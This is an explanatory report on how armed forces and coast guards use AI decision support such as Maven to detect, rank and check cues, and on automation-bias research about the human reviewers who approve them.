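# Human oversight of AI decision support in military and coast-guard command centres

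## What AI decision support does in a command centre

AI decision support is software that analyses data and gives people alerts, rankings or recommendations, but leaves the action to them. Armed forces and coast guards use it in command centres, the staffed rooms or networks where they gather information and direct forces. Its output might be a box around a vehicle in drone video, a warning that a tanker has stopped transmitting its position, a list of proposed targets in order of priority or a draft paragraph for an intelligence summary. A cue is any such item shown to a person. The reviewer is the analyst, operator or watchstander who checks the cue before it goes further.

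With AI decision support, a person still decides whether to kill, whereas much of the public argument about military AI concerns machines that might make that decision themselves. Decision support raises the more practical question of whether the person's check is good enough to catch the software's mistakes.

### The people in the room

*AI Decision Support Systems*, a policy memo by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, gives an example of how the technology is used in a strike cell, the group that finds targets, checks them and prepares attacks on them. Intelligence analysts ask the system to find and prioritise targets in an area, and it returns a ranked list with confidence levels, sources and an estimate of the likely harm to civilians. A targeting analyst picks one target and asks for ways to strike it. A Judge Advocate General officer (a military lawyer) and the commander who can authorise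 the strike then weigh the options.

Analysts, lawyers and commanders have very different powers. An analyst can drop a cue or pass it up the chain of command but cannot order an attack. The lawyer advises the commander, who makes the decision, so in US practice a legal objection carries weight but is not a veto.

A coast guard's command centre works round the clock, and its staff call it a watch floor. In a US Coast Guard sector, a communications watchstander listens for distress calls, one controller tracks vessels and weather, another manages open cases and sends out boats and aircraft, and a command duty officer leads the shift. Other countries use other titles. The watch can launch a rescue boat on its own authority, because people can die if help is delayed. Someone more senior decides whether to call off a search while people are still missing, and boarding a foreign ship often requires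 the consent of the state where it is registered.

Errors also have different consequences in a coast-guard watch and a strike cell. A watch that launches on a false alarm wastes fuel and tires a crew, but if it ignores a true alarm, someone may drown. In a strike cell, wrongly accepting a cue can kill the wrong people, though missing a rocket launcher can also lead to deaths.

### The path of a cue

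In both rooms a cue passes through six steps.

1. Detect. Software compares sensor data with a pattern. An image model marks a shape as a missile launcher, or a rule flags a ship whose AIS has gone silent. (AIS, the Automatic Identification System, is the radio broadcast by which ships report identity, position and course.)
2. Rank. The software puts the detections in order, by urgency, confidence or value, and the ones at the bottom may never reach a screen.
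3. Check. The reviewer asks whether the cue is true, current and relevant enough to act on. This is validation. On a watch floor it can be as simple as calling the ship by radio. For strikes, US doctrine separates target vetting, which tests whether the intelligence is accurate, from target validation, which asks whether hitting the target serves the commander's aims and whether the law and the rules of engagement allow it.
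4. Decide. Someone with the authority chooses to act, wait, collect more information or drop the matter.
5. Act. A boat leaves harbour, an aircraft diverts for a closer look, a missile launches.
6. Record the outcome. Somebody writes down what the cue turned out to be. On a busy shift this is an easy step to skip, yet without it nobody can work out later how often the software was right or how often reviewers caught it when it was wrong.

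People first become involved at the third step. The process can also return to an earlier step. In Rosen and Anderson-Samways's example, new intelligence shows that the target is about to move, so the targeting analyst has the system produce new options.

### Advice, weapons and the choice of what people see

An autonomous weapon identifies, tracks and attacks a target without further human intervention. Bode (2025), in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, defines the usual terms for human control. With a human in the loop, an operator must authorise the use of force. With a human on the loop, the system can detect and fire on its own, but a supervisor has a limited time to veto. With a human off the loop, nobody intervenes. These categories are less distinct in the field. Bode cites reports that Ukraine's army uses loitering munitions (drones that circle before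 diving on a target) that release force without human approval in the last stage of flight.

Because decision support leaves the decision to a human, regulators have largely left it alone. The Pentagon's main policy on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09, covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons but not software that recommends targets. Rosen and Anderson-Samways think this is a mistake, arguing that such systems "structure the decision space before the human enters it".

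Suppose 400 ships are in an area and the screen shows the ten that the software ranks as most suspicious. If the smuggler is ranked eleventh, nobody in the room makes a decision about that ship, however well the watchstander judges the ten on the screen.

The commander's options narrow in the same way. In the memo's example, the target is preparing to leave, and the system offers one revised strike using a munition with a larger blast radius. The commander now weighs the risk of escape against the risk to civilians nearby. The commander could still keep the site under watch and question the identification again, but the screen presents the choice as strike or lose the target. Project Ploughshares' *The Autonomous Conductor?*, an essay on AI and command, describes the cumulative effect as "cognitive compression", in which the human stays nominally in charge but within limits that the machine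 increasingly sets. Bode warns that the human in the loop can become ornamental.

AI decision support filters what commanders see. Even a tool that only draws a map has to leave things off it. Staff officers have always filtered too, and a briefing with three options has already discarded many others. But a commander can ask a staff officer why there is no fourth option and usually get a reason. It is harder to get an equally useful answer from a ranking model in the time available.

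### The main systems

The US Maven Smart System is the best-documented example. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* recounts that the Pentagon started Project Maven in April 2017 to apply machine learning to drone footage. Google, the first technology partner, withdrew in 2018 after employees protested, and the software company Palantir later built a full command platform. According to Palantir's demonstrations, the platform takes in data from more than 150 sources, including satellite images, radar and intercepted signals. Yellow boxes mark potential targets, blue outlines mark friendly forces and no-strike zones, and a recommender proposes which weapon to assign. Users can also track outcomes in the same interface, according to ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley*, so one product is used in nearly every step of the path above.

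The reporter Katrina Manson says in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026) that every US combatant command now uses Maven. In March 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered that Maven become a program of record by the end of September, according to *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026), a Reuters report published by Newsmax. That status brings stable long-term funding. Eight days before the deadline, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reported that the change was still due by then. It also quotes James Mazol, a senior Pentagon official, as saying that Maven had about 50,000 users in January and over 100,000 in September. Tom's Hardware reported more than 20,000 active users in March, so the two counts probably measure different things.

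The language models inside Maven changed during the year. Anthropic's Claude was part of the system when the United States attacked Iran on 28 February. TVN24's *Problemy Pentagonu z AI. "Nie można po prostu podłączyć i uruchomić"*, citing the BBC's sources, reports that analysts used Maven to go through satellite images and drone video, and that Claude and other language models then helped identify possible targets and prepare one-page reports for superiors. But Anthropic had refused to lift its limits on mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the day before the war began the Pentagon set a six-month deadline for removing the company's products.

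Accounts differ on when the Pentagon stopped using Claude. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said in September that all Maven work had moved "months ago". He added that Maven's users had tried newer versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok. But people familiar with the matter told the BBC that the department was still using Claude, including in operations against Iran, until about a week before it announced on 5 October that it had stopped, according to MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*. Both accounts could be true if Maven switched before other systems, which would fit Michael's estimate that the migration of classified systems as a whole was about 90% complete. The dates still rest on statements from officials and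 unnamed sources.

There is less dispute about the replacements for Anthropic's models. Shyam Sankar, Palantir's technology chief, said on 11 October that the Pentagon now uses models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, along with open-weight models (whose parameters anyone can download and run) such as Nvidia's Nemotron, and that people who build applications choose among them (Stan, 2026, *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*). Sankar, whose company sells the platform, also said the switch had no operational impact. That may be true, but the pattern of errors can change even when work continues smoothly, and reviewers who learned one model's weak spots have to learn the next one's.

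Israel's Gospel and Lavender systems are known mainly through reporting by the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call. They report that Gospel proposes buildings and other structures as targets, and that Lavender rates individuals as suspected members of armed groups. The Israeli military has disputed that account and describes its systems as aids to analysts, who must check each target themselves.

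Ukraine's Delta is a shared digital map of the battlefield that combines drone video, satellite images and reports from units and informants. Russia's Svod appears to have a similar purpose. Project Ploughshares says it is meant to combine information from sensors, drones and battlefield reports into one picture for commanders and forward units, and that it was developed partly because Russian officers could not make timely decisions. Svod is less centralised than the systems the United States has tried to build.

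Coast guards mostly use tools that help determine which area of sea gets attention first, rather than tools for directing weapons. The European Maritime Safety Agency combines AIS with satellite images and other position reports, and alerts national authorities when a ship's behaviour matches a pattern they have chosen, such as a meeting with another vessel in open water. The US Coast Guard plans searches with software that simulates how people and boats drift and recommends where to look.

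### The case for adoption

Sensors collect more than analysts can look at, and the shortage of analysts is getting worse in some places. Bode names Japan and the United Kingdom among the countries that struggle to recruit and keep military personnel. An AI-sorted feed should be compared with leaving much of the material unopened, because no command has enough people to read everything carefully. The unopened material may show an ambush, a sinking boat or children in a courtyard.

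Manson traces Maven to its builders' experience of the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, where the United States had enormous firepower but could not always direct it to the right place. Roadside bombs were the main killer of American troops, and Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who drove the project, was trying to understand them using analogue records. In this account, better data handling protects both soldiers and civilians. At sea, the argument for AI decision support is about time, because a person in cold water may survive for only an hour or two.

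AI decision support appears to save a lot of labour. US Transportation Command, which moves troops and cargo, built a tool inside Maven that summarises the past 24 hours for its commander in about 15 seconds. The Vanguard USA's *Transcom built about 33 AI apps in Iran war, official says* reports an official there as saying that this used to take four to five hours of staff time, but it found no independent check of the figure. Sankar claims a larger saving in strike planning, saying that one person now does in four hours what took 50 people two weeks.

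Those claims are about speed, and they come from people with a stake in the programme. Evidence that the tools make strikes more accurate is much weaker. In *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, Shabibi (2026) examined early military use of AI in Somalia and found no evidence that it reduced harm. Civilian harm increased after the technology arrived. The increase alone does not show that Maven was the cause, because the number and type of strikes may also have changed, but the advocates' claim of greater precision has no support there. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Data Is the Target* says these systems have spread rapidly because militaries "believe they are working", and the evidence so far probably does not support a stronger claim.

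### Four names for misplaced trust

These tools are attractive mainly because they produce more cues than people could find by themselves, but they also produce more than people can easily verify. The reviewers who most need help have the least time to question it. Reports from Gaza describe checks as short as 20 seconds. Bloomberg reported that US staff had relied too heavily on Maven before the strike on a school in Minab, Iran, an account that Sankar rejects, according to Clubic's *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic*. If the check becomes a formality, people will still sign off on every decision, but without exercising the judgement that their signature is supposed to certify.

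Researchers call the underlying tendency automation bias, which means relying on automated output more than its accuracy warrants. A shopper shows it, for example, by adding up the basket correctly, seeing a higher total on the till and paying that total without checking the receipt. Bode notes that the tendency grows under pressure and stress, which is a concern for anyone planning to use the tools in a war.

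Automation bias can lead to two kinds of mistake. A commission error is acting on a machine's wrong advice, as when a driver follows a navigation app the wrong way down a one-way street. An omission error is missing something because the machine did not flag it, as when someone sends a letter with "form" in place of "from" because the spellchecker did not underline it. Omission errors are harder to notice afterwards because there is no alert to review.

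Algorithm aversion is the opposite failure, the rejection of automated advice that is correct or more reliable than one's own judgement. For example, someone caught in the rain after a dry forecast stops using forecasts, judges by the sky instead and gets wet more often. A command can cause algorithm aversion by simply ordering its reviewers to be more sceptical. A watchstander who has learned to dismiss alerts from a detector that often raises false alarms will also dismiss a true alert.

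## How sensor data becomes a ranked list of cues

Software turns raw sensor data into a ranked list by detecting objects in each sensor's data, matching the detections with one another, scoring the results, dropping those below a threshold and ranking the rest. Even a good detector raises many false alarms when its targets are rare, partly because of the sensors and partly because non-targets far outnumber targets.

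### Detecting objects in one sensor

An image detector draws boxes around objects in a picture and gives each box a label, such as "truck" or "fishing vessel", and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Engineers train the detector on a large set of images that people have already boxed and labelled, adjusting the model until its boxes and labels resemble the human ones. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes this process as the origin of Maven's yellow boxes. Analysts then confirm or correct the labels.

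Felten, Gross and Michel (2026) explain in *Local Non-Maximum Suppression* that satellite images are hard for detectors because the targets are often tiny and lie at any angle, and because detectors lose accuracy on very large images unless software first cuts them into tiles. But a ship that lies across the edge of a tile can be detected as two ships, or appear as half a ship that resembles nothing in the training data. If the tiles overlap, the same ship can be detected twice, and software must then delete the duplicate without deleting a real vessel moored alongside.

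Detectors also get worse in conditions unlike their training data. Soldiers in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which developed the Maven Smart System through a series of exercises, noticed an algorithm degrade as the weather shifted and worked with the developers to improve it, according to *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024). The mismatch was larger in Ukraine in early 2022. The early algorithms were not adapted to snow or to tanks, Katrina Manson says in the podcast interview *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026). The Americans gathered more satellite images and had technology companies retrain the models overnight, using the long column of tanks heading for Kyiv.

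In both cases somebody noticed, but that is not guaranteed, because a screen without boxes looks the same whether there are no tanks or the model cannot recognise tanks in snow.

Armies also modify their equipment to defeat detection. In *Sensing the Threat*, Pierson (2026) warns that these changes and other forms of deception can quickly make models trained on a fixed dataset obsolete. Pierson was director for analysis at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite imagery for the US government and for several years produced Maven's image models. She adds that secrecy rules often keep developers from the images they need for retraining, and that approval processes freeze a model while conditions change. The level of detail needed also depends on the use. An intelligence analyst may only need to know that an object is a tank, but a strike may depend on whether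 it is a T-72 or a T-90, and labels that specific are harder to get.

The US Coast Guard has flown drones with computer vision from its large cutters. In *How the Coast Guard is making sense of data*, Murray (2025) says such drones can pick out surface targets across wide stretches of ocean, so that operators look only at the most relevant contacts. The service is still working with other agencies on detecting small, more difficult objects, including people and debris. Rescue crews most need to find these, but Murray gives no error rates for them.

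### Matching detections across sensors

A single detection records a position and a time. To follow a ship, software has to work out which radar returns, image detections and AIS messages come from the same vessel and join them into a track. The Coast Guard does this with Minotaur, which it has long used on its aircraft and is now extending to cutters.

Software commonly predicts where an object should be from its last known position, course and speed, then searches for a new detection nearby. Suppose a radar satellite passes over a ship whose latest AIS message is ten minutes old. At 12 knots, the ship has travelled two nautical miles since then. If it turned, the software searches in the wrong place and shows the ship as two objects, an AIS track with no radar contact and a radar contact with no AIS track. The radar contact can then set off a false alert for a "dark" ship, one that has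 stopped broadcasting. Searching a wider area would fix this case, but in a crowded strait it also makes the software more likely to assign a nearby trawler's identity to a tanker's radar return.

A contact without AIS often has an innocent explanation. Many small boats have no obligation to carry a transmitter, and receivers lose messages in busy waters. AIS data is also weaker evidence than it seems, because each ship reports its own identity and position. A crew can enter another vessel's number or broadcast a false location, and jammed or faked satellite-navigation signals can make a ship transmit the wrong position without its crew intending it. A second AIS feed doesn't help detect spoofing, because it repeats the same broadcast. Similarly, a cue marked "three sources" may rest on one source that reached the system by three routes. A radar return or photograph from the claimed position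 is much better evidence than another AIS feed.

Stored records go out of date too. The school in Minab stood inside a naval compound until a wall appeared between 2013 and 2016, according to satellite analysis by Amnesty International cited in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026). A fused map can hide the age of such a record because one symbol can represent both a new image and a ten-year-old building label.

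### What a score means

Once the data are joined, software gives each result a score. The score may be the detector's confidence, a count of suspicious behaviours or the output of a separate model. Software can also score areas rather than vehicles or ships. *Raven Sentry* describes a US system for Afghanistan that combined environmental factors, imagery, news reports and social media posts to predict which areas were at risk of insurgent attack, so that analysts knew where to focus.

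A confidence score of 0.8 means an 80% chance of being right only if the system is calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches its actual accuracy. Testing this means collecting many cues with scores near 0.8 and counting how many were correct. If only 55 in 100 were correct, the system is overconfident at that level.

A system can rank cues well even if its scores are poorly calibrated. If an engineer halves every score, the order of the list stays the same, but a cue that showed 0.8 now shows 0.4. A team can therefore show that its system usually ranks real threats above harmless objects without showing that any score is a probability.

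Calibration can also fail when a system moves from the laboratory to the field. Developers often make rare targets far more common in the training set than in real life, so that the model has enough examples to learn from. If half the training examples are smugglers' boats and the scores are perfectly calibrated on that set, a score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1 that a boat is a smuggler's. In waters where one boat in 200 is a smuggler's, the starting odds are 1 to 199 instead of 1 to 1, so the same score means odds of 9 to 199, or a probability of about 4%. The screen still shows 0.9 unless somebody corrects for the new mix. This calculation assumes that only the mix has changed and that the boats themselves look just as they did in training.

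Pierson notes that doctrine for handling confidence scores and uncertainty in operations is limited. Without such doctrine, one unit may treat a score of 0.9 as near certainty while another treats it as a reason to look again.

### From a threshold to a pile of false alerts

The system then needs a threshold, the score above which it raises an alert. Three measures describe the result:

- **Sensitivity** is the share of the cases that matter that the system flags. Engineers also call it recall.
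- **Specificity** is the share of harmless cases that the system leaves unflagged.
- **Precision** is the share of flagged cases that really matter.

Sensitivity and specificity measure how often the detector is right about cases it should flag and cases it should not, respectively. Precision also depends on the base rate, the share of all cases that the detector should flag.

Suppose a watch follows 2,000 vessel tracks a day, of which 10 matter, a base rate of 0.5%. The system has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%.

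| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracks that matter | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Harmless tracks | 99.5 | 1,890.5 | 1,990 |
| All tracks | 108.5 | 1,891.5 | 2,000 |

The counts include half-tracks because they are averages over many days. Of 108.5 alerts, 9 are true, so precision is about 8%. Most errors are false alerts on harmless ships, because there are 199 harmless ships for every ship that matters.

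The general formula, with every quantity written as a fraction, is:

precision = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [(sensitivity × base rate) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

If a tip places the same ten ships in a corridor with only 200 tracks, the base rate rises to 5%. The same detector still finds 9 of the 10 but raises only 9.5 false alerts, so precision rises to about 49%. To reach about the same precision across all 2,000 tracks, the detector would need a specificity of around 99.5%, with sensitivity still at 90%.

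An accuracy figure can hide all this. The system in the original example classifies 95% of tracks correctly. Software that never raised an alert would classify 99.5% correctly but miss every ship it should have flagged.

Base rates also explain an argument Manson has heard about a possible war in the western Pacific. The argument is that if commercial ships have had time to leave a declared area of sea, an algorithm need only detect that something is there, without identifying the ship. If most of the remaining vessels were hostile, even a mediocre detector would have high precision. But this depends on the civilian boats having left, which the detector's test results cannot confirm.

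Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. A stricter setting might cut sensitivity to 60% and raise specificity to 99.5%. The watch would then get 6 true alerts and about 10 false ones, a much more manageable number, but would miss 4 ships instead of 1. The right setting depends on how harmful a miss is compared with a wasted check, and a rescue service and a strike cell have reason to set it differently.

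Published test results usually depend on a choice of threshold that readers don't see. According to the manual for detectors made by Ultralytics, a computer-vision company, the software reports precision and recall at the threshold that best balances them, about 0.20 in the manual's example. A command that sets its alert threshold at 0.6 should expect different figures. By the manual's standard, a detection is correct when the predicted and true boxes overlap by at least half of the area they cover together. That may be enough for counting trucks in a car park, but it is a loose standard for aiming a weapon at one of them.

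### What a ranked list hides

Suppose the watch has time to check 20 alerts a day. If the 108 alerts were in random order, the first 20 would include, on average, fewer than two of the nine true ones. A useful ranking puts most of the nine near the top. In both cases, nobody checks the other 88 alerts, and the system raised no alert for the tenth ship that mattered.

This also distorts what the command can learn. Its log shows how many of the reviewed cues were false, so the command can estimate precision for those cues. It cannot estimate sensitivity from the same log, because nobody recorded whether an unchecked track was, for example, a smuggler or a fishing boat. If engineers later retrain the model only on reviewed cases, the new version learns mostly from the kinds of ship that the old version ranked highly.

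The type of cut-off affects which cues appear on the screen. A score threshold, such as showing everything above 0.7, gives a long list on a busy day and perhaps an empty one on a quiet day. A fixed count, such as showing the top 20, fills the screen with weak cues on a quiet day and can leave the twenty-first boat off the list during a mass rescue.

Rank is also a poor guide to certainty, because a priority score often combines how likely something is with how much it matters. Suppose the score multiplies the two. A track with a 90% chance of being an unlicensed fishing boat and an importance of 1 scores 0.9, while a track with a 5% chance of being a crowded boat taking on water and an importance of 20 scores 1.0. The possible sinking rightly ranks first, even though 19 out of 20 such alerts would be false. If a manager lowers the importance of sinking boats from 20 to 15, the order reverses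 even though nothing has changed at sea.

Separate scores for likelihood and importance would let the reviewer see which one put a cue at the top of the list. Language models may make the two even harder to tell apart. According to CSIS, Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at NGA, told Manson that such models can take in thousands of image detections and find patterns across time. Any errors in the detections carry over into those patterns, and a written summary may leave out the scores that would have helped the reader notice them.

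### How accurate fielded systems are

The best-known accuracy figure for Maven comes from tests in which it correctly identified objects about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts working with the 18th Airborne Corps. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a news summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports these results and adds that the training data emphasised deserts and that performance fell elsewhere. The summary credits Bloomberg, whose article was Manson's *AI Warfare Is Already Here* (2024). The figure is therefore at least two years old, and developers have had ample time to replace the models tested.

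It is also incomplete. If 60% means sensitivity, Maven would find six of every ten objects, but the summary does not give the number of boxes Maven drew around the wrong things, so readers cannot calculate its precision.

A comparison between software and analysts also has to account for the images analysts never open. An executive at the satellite company Maxar told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review one day of the company's imagery. If objects are spread evenly across the images, a team that opens a tenth of them and finds 84% of the objects in those images has found 8.4% of the total. Software that scans every image and finds 60% of the objects has found far more, although someone still has to separate its correct detections from its false ones.

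Earlier accuracy figures conflict. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* repeats a Defense One report that the first algorithm identified people, vehicles and types of building with about 80% accuracy a week into its combat trials. Kraus (2026), in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Manson's book, reports that special operators in the first deployment, in Somalia, found the software useless and disconnected it. They later got some value from it with a contractor's help, but its detections were wrong more than half the time.

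The two figures may measure different things. Suppose one in ten patches of video contains a vehicle, and a detector has 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity. In 1,000 patches, it finds 80 of the 100 vehicles and raises 90 false alerts, so more than half of its alerts are false. Neither account gives enough detail to show whether this happened. The Somalia software was still of some use despite its low precision. During one live raid, an algorithm picked out a person hiding in bushes whom none of the human screeners had seen.

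The 2024 figures appear to be the latest public comparison of Maven with human analysts. Mark Munsell, whose directorate at NGA oversaw Maven, said in 2023 that its detection performance was classified, according to Via Satellite (2023). He also said that analysts expected 100% accuracy, and that commanders expected that plus locations correct to within two metres. CSIS says that the wider Maven platform has improved dramatically since the exercises of 2023 and 2024, but gives no detection rate. Pierson goes further, calling computer vision mature and blaming institutions for its slow adoption. She may have seen classified evidence for that view, but the public figures are too old and too vague to confirm it.

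Defense Daily's *Maven Speeding Ability To Comb Through Imagery, NGA's Whitworth Says* reports that analysts sorted through 40% more imagery in a year with help from computer vision. If error rates and the mix of objects stayed the same, they also received 40% more false detections.

Republic World's *Maven Smart System Explained* gives a "10% false positive rate" for Israel's Lavender without explaining how it was measured. The phrase has two common readings. In the statistical sense, it means that the system wrongly flags 10% of the people who don't belong to an armed group. In a population of 100,000 with 2,000 members, that would be 9,800 people. In everyday use, it often means that 10% of the names on the list are wrong, which would be 200 people on a list of 2,000.

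NGA has started to set common standards for such claims. DefenseScoop (2024) reported on the agency's pilot programme for accrediting computer-vision models, and MeriTalk later reported that the agency had accredited two, including one from Maven, using formal criteria and a standard model card (a short document that describes a model and its test results). A command cannot predict from accreditation alone how many of its alerts will be true, because that also depends on local traffic. It could estimate the number for its own area if the card listed sensitivity and specificity by terrain, weather and threshold.

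## Why people accept or overlook machine errors

Psychologists have studied commission and omission errors since the early 1990s, mostly with pilots, students and doctors. In their experiments, people often made mistakes even though the correct information was easy to find. Researchers still disagree about why this happens and how large the effect is.

### The founding experiment

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the best-known test in 1999. They asked whether an automated aid makes people less watchful, or whether people would miss the same events without one. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes how 80 students flew a simplified aircraft on a computer. Their most demanding task was keeping a moving circle centred with a joystick. They also had to press a button whenever the aircraft passed a waypoint on a map or a gauge moved into its red zone.

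Half the students had an aid that announced these events and told them which button to press. The other half watched the map and gauges without an aid. Each student faced 100 events over eight trials. The aid failed to announce six of them and gave a wrong instruction for six others. The experimenters had warned the aided group that the aid could fail in both ways, and that the map and gauges were always right.

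| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses at the 88 events the aid handled properly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Events missed, of the 6 the aid did not announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong instructions followed, of 6 | 3.92 | none given |
| Correct responses at all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it did not announce, while those without it missed 3%. The students with the aid also followed 65% of its wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six.

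Yet the aid helped overall, with about 11 more correct responses at the routine events and about six fewer at the events where it failed, for a net gain of five. The aided students scored very close to the aid itself, which handled 88 of 100 events correctly, but they weren't simply copying it. They made errors on about five events that it got right and caught fewer than half of its 12 failures.

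A net gain of five counts every event equally, but one wrong strike could outweigh many routine cues handled well. A command would therefore need to know which events it had lost. The experiment can't settle that question because its participants were students earning course credit, and no lives depended on their responses.

### Compliance and reliance

Compliance means acting when the system raises an alert, and reliance means relaxing when it raises none. Both are sensible with a good system, and a watch floor could hardly work without them. But too much compliance produces commission errors, and too much reliance produces omission errors.

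Pilots in simulators have complied too readily with automated alerts. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) describes simulated flights in which the alert system falsely announced an engine fire. Although the experimenters had reminded the pilots beforehand that five other indicators of a fire were available, virtually all of the pilots shut the engine down, then stated in a questionnaire that the alert alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. According to *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in medicine, clinicians in one study also accepted a wrong automated diagnosis of an irregular heartbeat in a quarter of cases.

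Excessive reliance is harder to unlearn, because an omission error leaves no alert to review. In the earlier example of a watch with 2,000 vessel tracks a day, the one ship the detector misses is among about 1,890 unflagged tracks. A watchstander who checked 20 of those at random every day would find a missed ship about once in three months, and the check would seem a waste of time on all the other days.

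Watchstanders learn more quickly from false alerts. Only 8% of that watch's alerts are true, so a run of 20 false ones has a probability of about 18% if they arrive in random order. After a few such runs, a watchstander may stop taking alerts seriously while still assuming that unflagged ships are harmless. One person can therefore comply too little with alerts and rely too much on their absence in the same shift, which a command will miss if it asks only whether its staff "trust the system".

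Researchers define automation bias differently, which makes their results harder to compare. Skitka counts both commission and omission errors as automation bias. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, link automation bias to wrong advice and use "complacency" for what happens when advice is missing. One paper's rate of automation bias can therefore include missed events that another paper would exclude.

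### How the errors arise

At least four processes can lead to these errors, and they can occur together.

The simplest reason is that people take a mental shortcut. Deciding whether a grey shape is a missile launcher takes effort, while reading the system's label takes almost none, so the reviewer relies on the label instead of judging the image. People do this with most tools most of the time, and it usually works.

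Reviewers may also look at less of the raw evidence. Experiments on electronic prescribing, in which software warns of dangerous drug combinations, recorded whether people opened the reference material and for how long. People spent less time on it when they had the software's help, and those who looked less made more errors when the software was wrong. Unlike someone taking the shortcut, a reviewer who does this may intend to judge independently but stop collecting evidence too early. For example, an analyst might judge a target from one frame of a drone video instead of watching the full minute.

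Vigilance also fades when failures are rare. Someone who has watched a screen for hours without finding a fault expects no fault in the next minute, and their attention drifts to other work. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the experiments on this in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* and found that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. A watchstander with a radio call to answer will probably take attention away from the display that seems to need no checking.

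Finally, people defer to a source they think knows better. A reviewer may see that the evidence conflicts with the software and side with the software anyway. People also do less when they share a job. Skitka cites an earlier experiment in which people watching for brief flashes on a screen made more than twice as many errors in groups of three as alone. Aviation Today reports that the same can happen when the partner is a computer. In the 1999 experiment, students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and waypoints made more errors of both kinds.

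*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) distinguishes two forms of automation bias. In the weak form, people follow the system without consulting evidence that contradicts it. In the strong form, they know about that evidence and follow the system anyway. The paper treats the weak form as something like negligence and the strong form as a surrender of judgement.

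Putting the image beside the label might help an analyst who never opened the image, but a bigger image probably won't help one who studied it and accepted the label anyway. An error log that records only "approved" cannot show which happened, though a record of which files the analyst opened would rule out some explanations.

Researchers disagree over how much of the problem comes from excessive trust. Parasuraman and Manzey give it a central role. But the students in Skitka's study underestimated the aid, thinking it announced only 81% of events when it announced 94%, and they still relied on it too much and missed many of the events it left out. Her results also show that students who noticed more wrong instructions tended to follow fewer of them, but a passage in the same report states the opposite, so that link is uncertain.

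Jovchevski and colleagues describe other work by Skitka that may reconcile these findings. People's belief in the computer's superiority strongly predicted whether they would follow bad advice when all the relevant data were easy to see, but attention and effort mattered more when the data were hard to find. If that is right, trust matters most when a cue has its photograph attached, and effort matters most when the cue's sources are spread across four databases.

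They also exclude some errors from automation bias. If a commander gives an analyst more targets than anyone could check properly, the resulting mistakes come from the workload, and they argue that blaming the analyst's bias is wrong. This seems correct, and it applies to some of the 20-second checks reported from Gaza.

### How better software can weaken the check

A decision aid that is nearly always right gives people little practice in catching its errors and little reason to look for them. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, a medical review, says that users are least likely to catch the errors of a system that has generally been reliable, especially when they are busy or near the end of a shift. It adds that users' tendency to stop searching is reportedly strongest when the machine classes a case as normal.

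More reliable software can reduce the number of errors that get through even if its reviewers become less vigilant. Suppose one detector is wrong on 100 of every 1,000 cues and its wary reviewers catch 60 of those errors, so 40 get through. A better detector is wrong on only 10, and its more relaxed reviewers catch 2. Only 8 errors get through, although the share that reviewers catch has fallen from 60% to 20%.

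Then snow falls, or the enemy starts covering its vehicles with netting, and the better detector gets 100 cues in 1,000 wrong. If its reviewers still catch 20% of the errors, 80 get through, twice as many as with the worse detector. The numbers are invented, but they show why a long period of good results can leave reviewers poorly prepared for a rise in errors.

The reviewers might notice the change and become more careful, depending partly on how they learn about reliability. *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?* examined this kind of learning in an experiment in which people classified vessels with an automated aid. The paper suggests that busy operators may stop tracking the aid's performance and fall back on their earlier opinion of it. This is a conjecture, because the participants had only one task. If it is correct, watch teams are slowest to notice a failing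 detector when they rely on it most.

A reviewer who checks AI cues lightly may be using attention well. If 99 cues in 100 are right, fully checking each one wastes most of the time spent. This reasoning fails when a single error could do serious harm, or when the software's reliability was measured in a different place or season. It also fails if the command counts the reviewer's approval as an independent safeguard, because a light check adds little to what the software has already done.

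### Attention and first impressions in a ranked list

A ranked list encourages both compliance and reliance. A high position works like an alert because it suggests that the cue deserves action, while a low position works like the absence of one. The classic experiments did not use ranked lists of ships or targets, so applying their results here requires some inference, but the same pressures are present. Reviewers start at the top with fresh attention and tire as they work down, and a tired reviewer can easily justify dismissing a cue because it is ranked 18th.

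Suppose the software lists an overloaded migrant boat at number 18, having mistaken it for a fishing vessel. A watchstander who saw the radar track first might wonder why a fishing vessel was moving so slowly with no nets out, but one who first sees "fishing vessel, low priority" already has an explanation for the slow speed.

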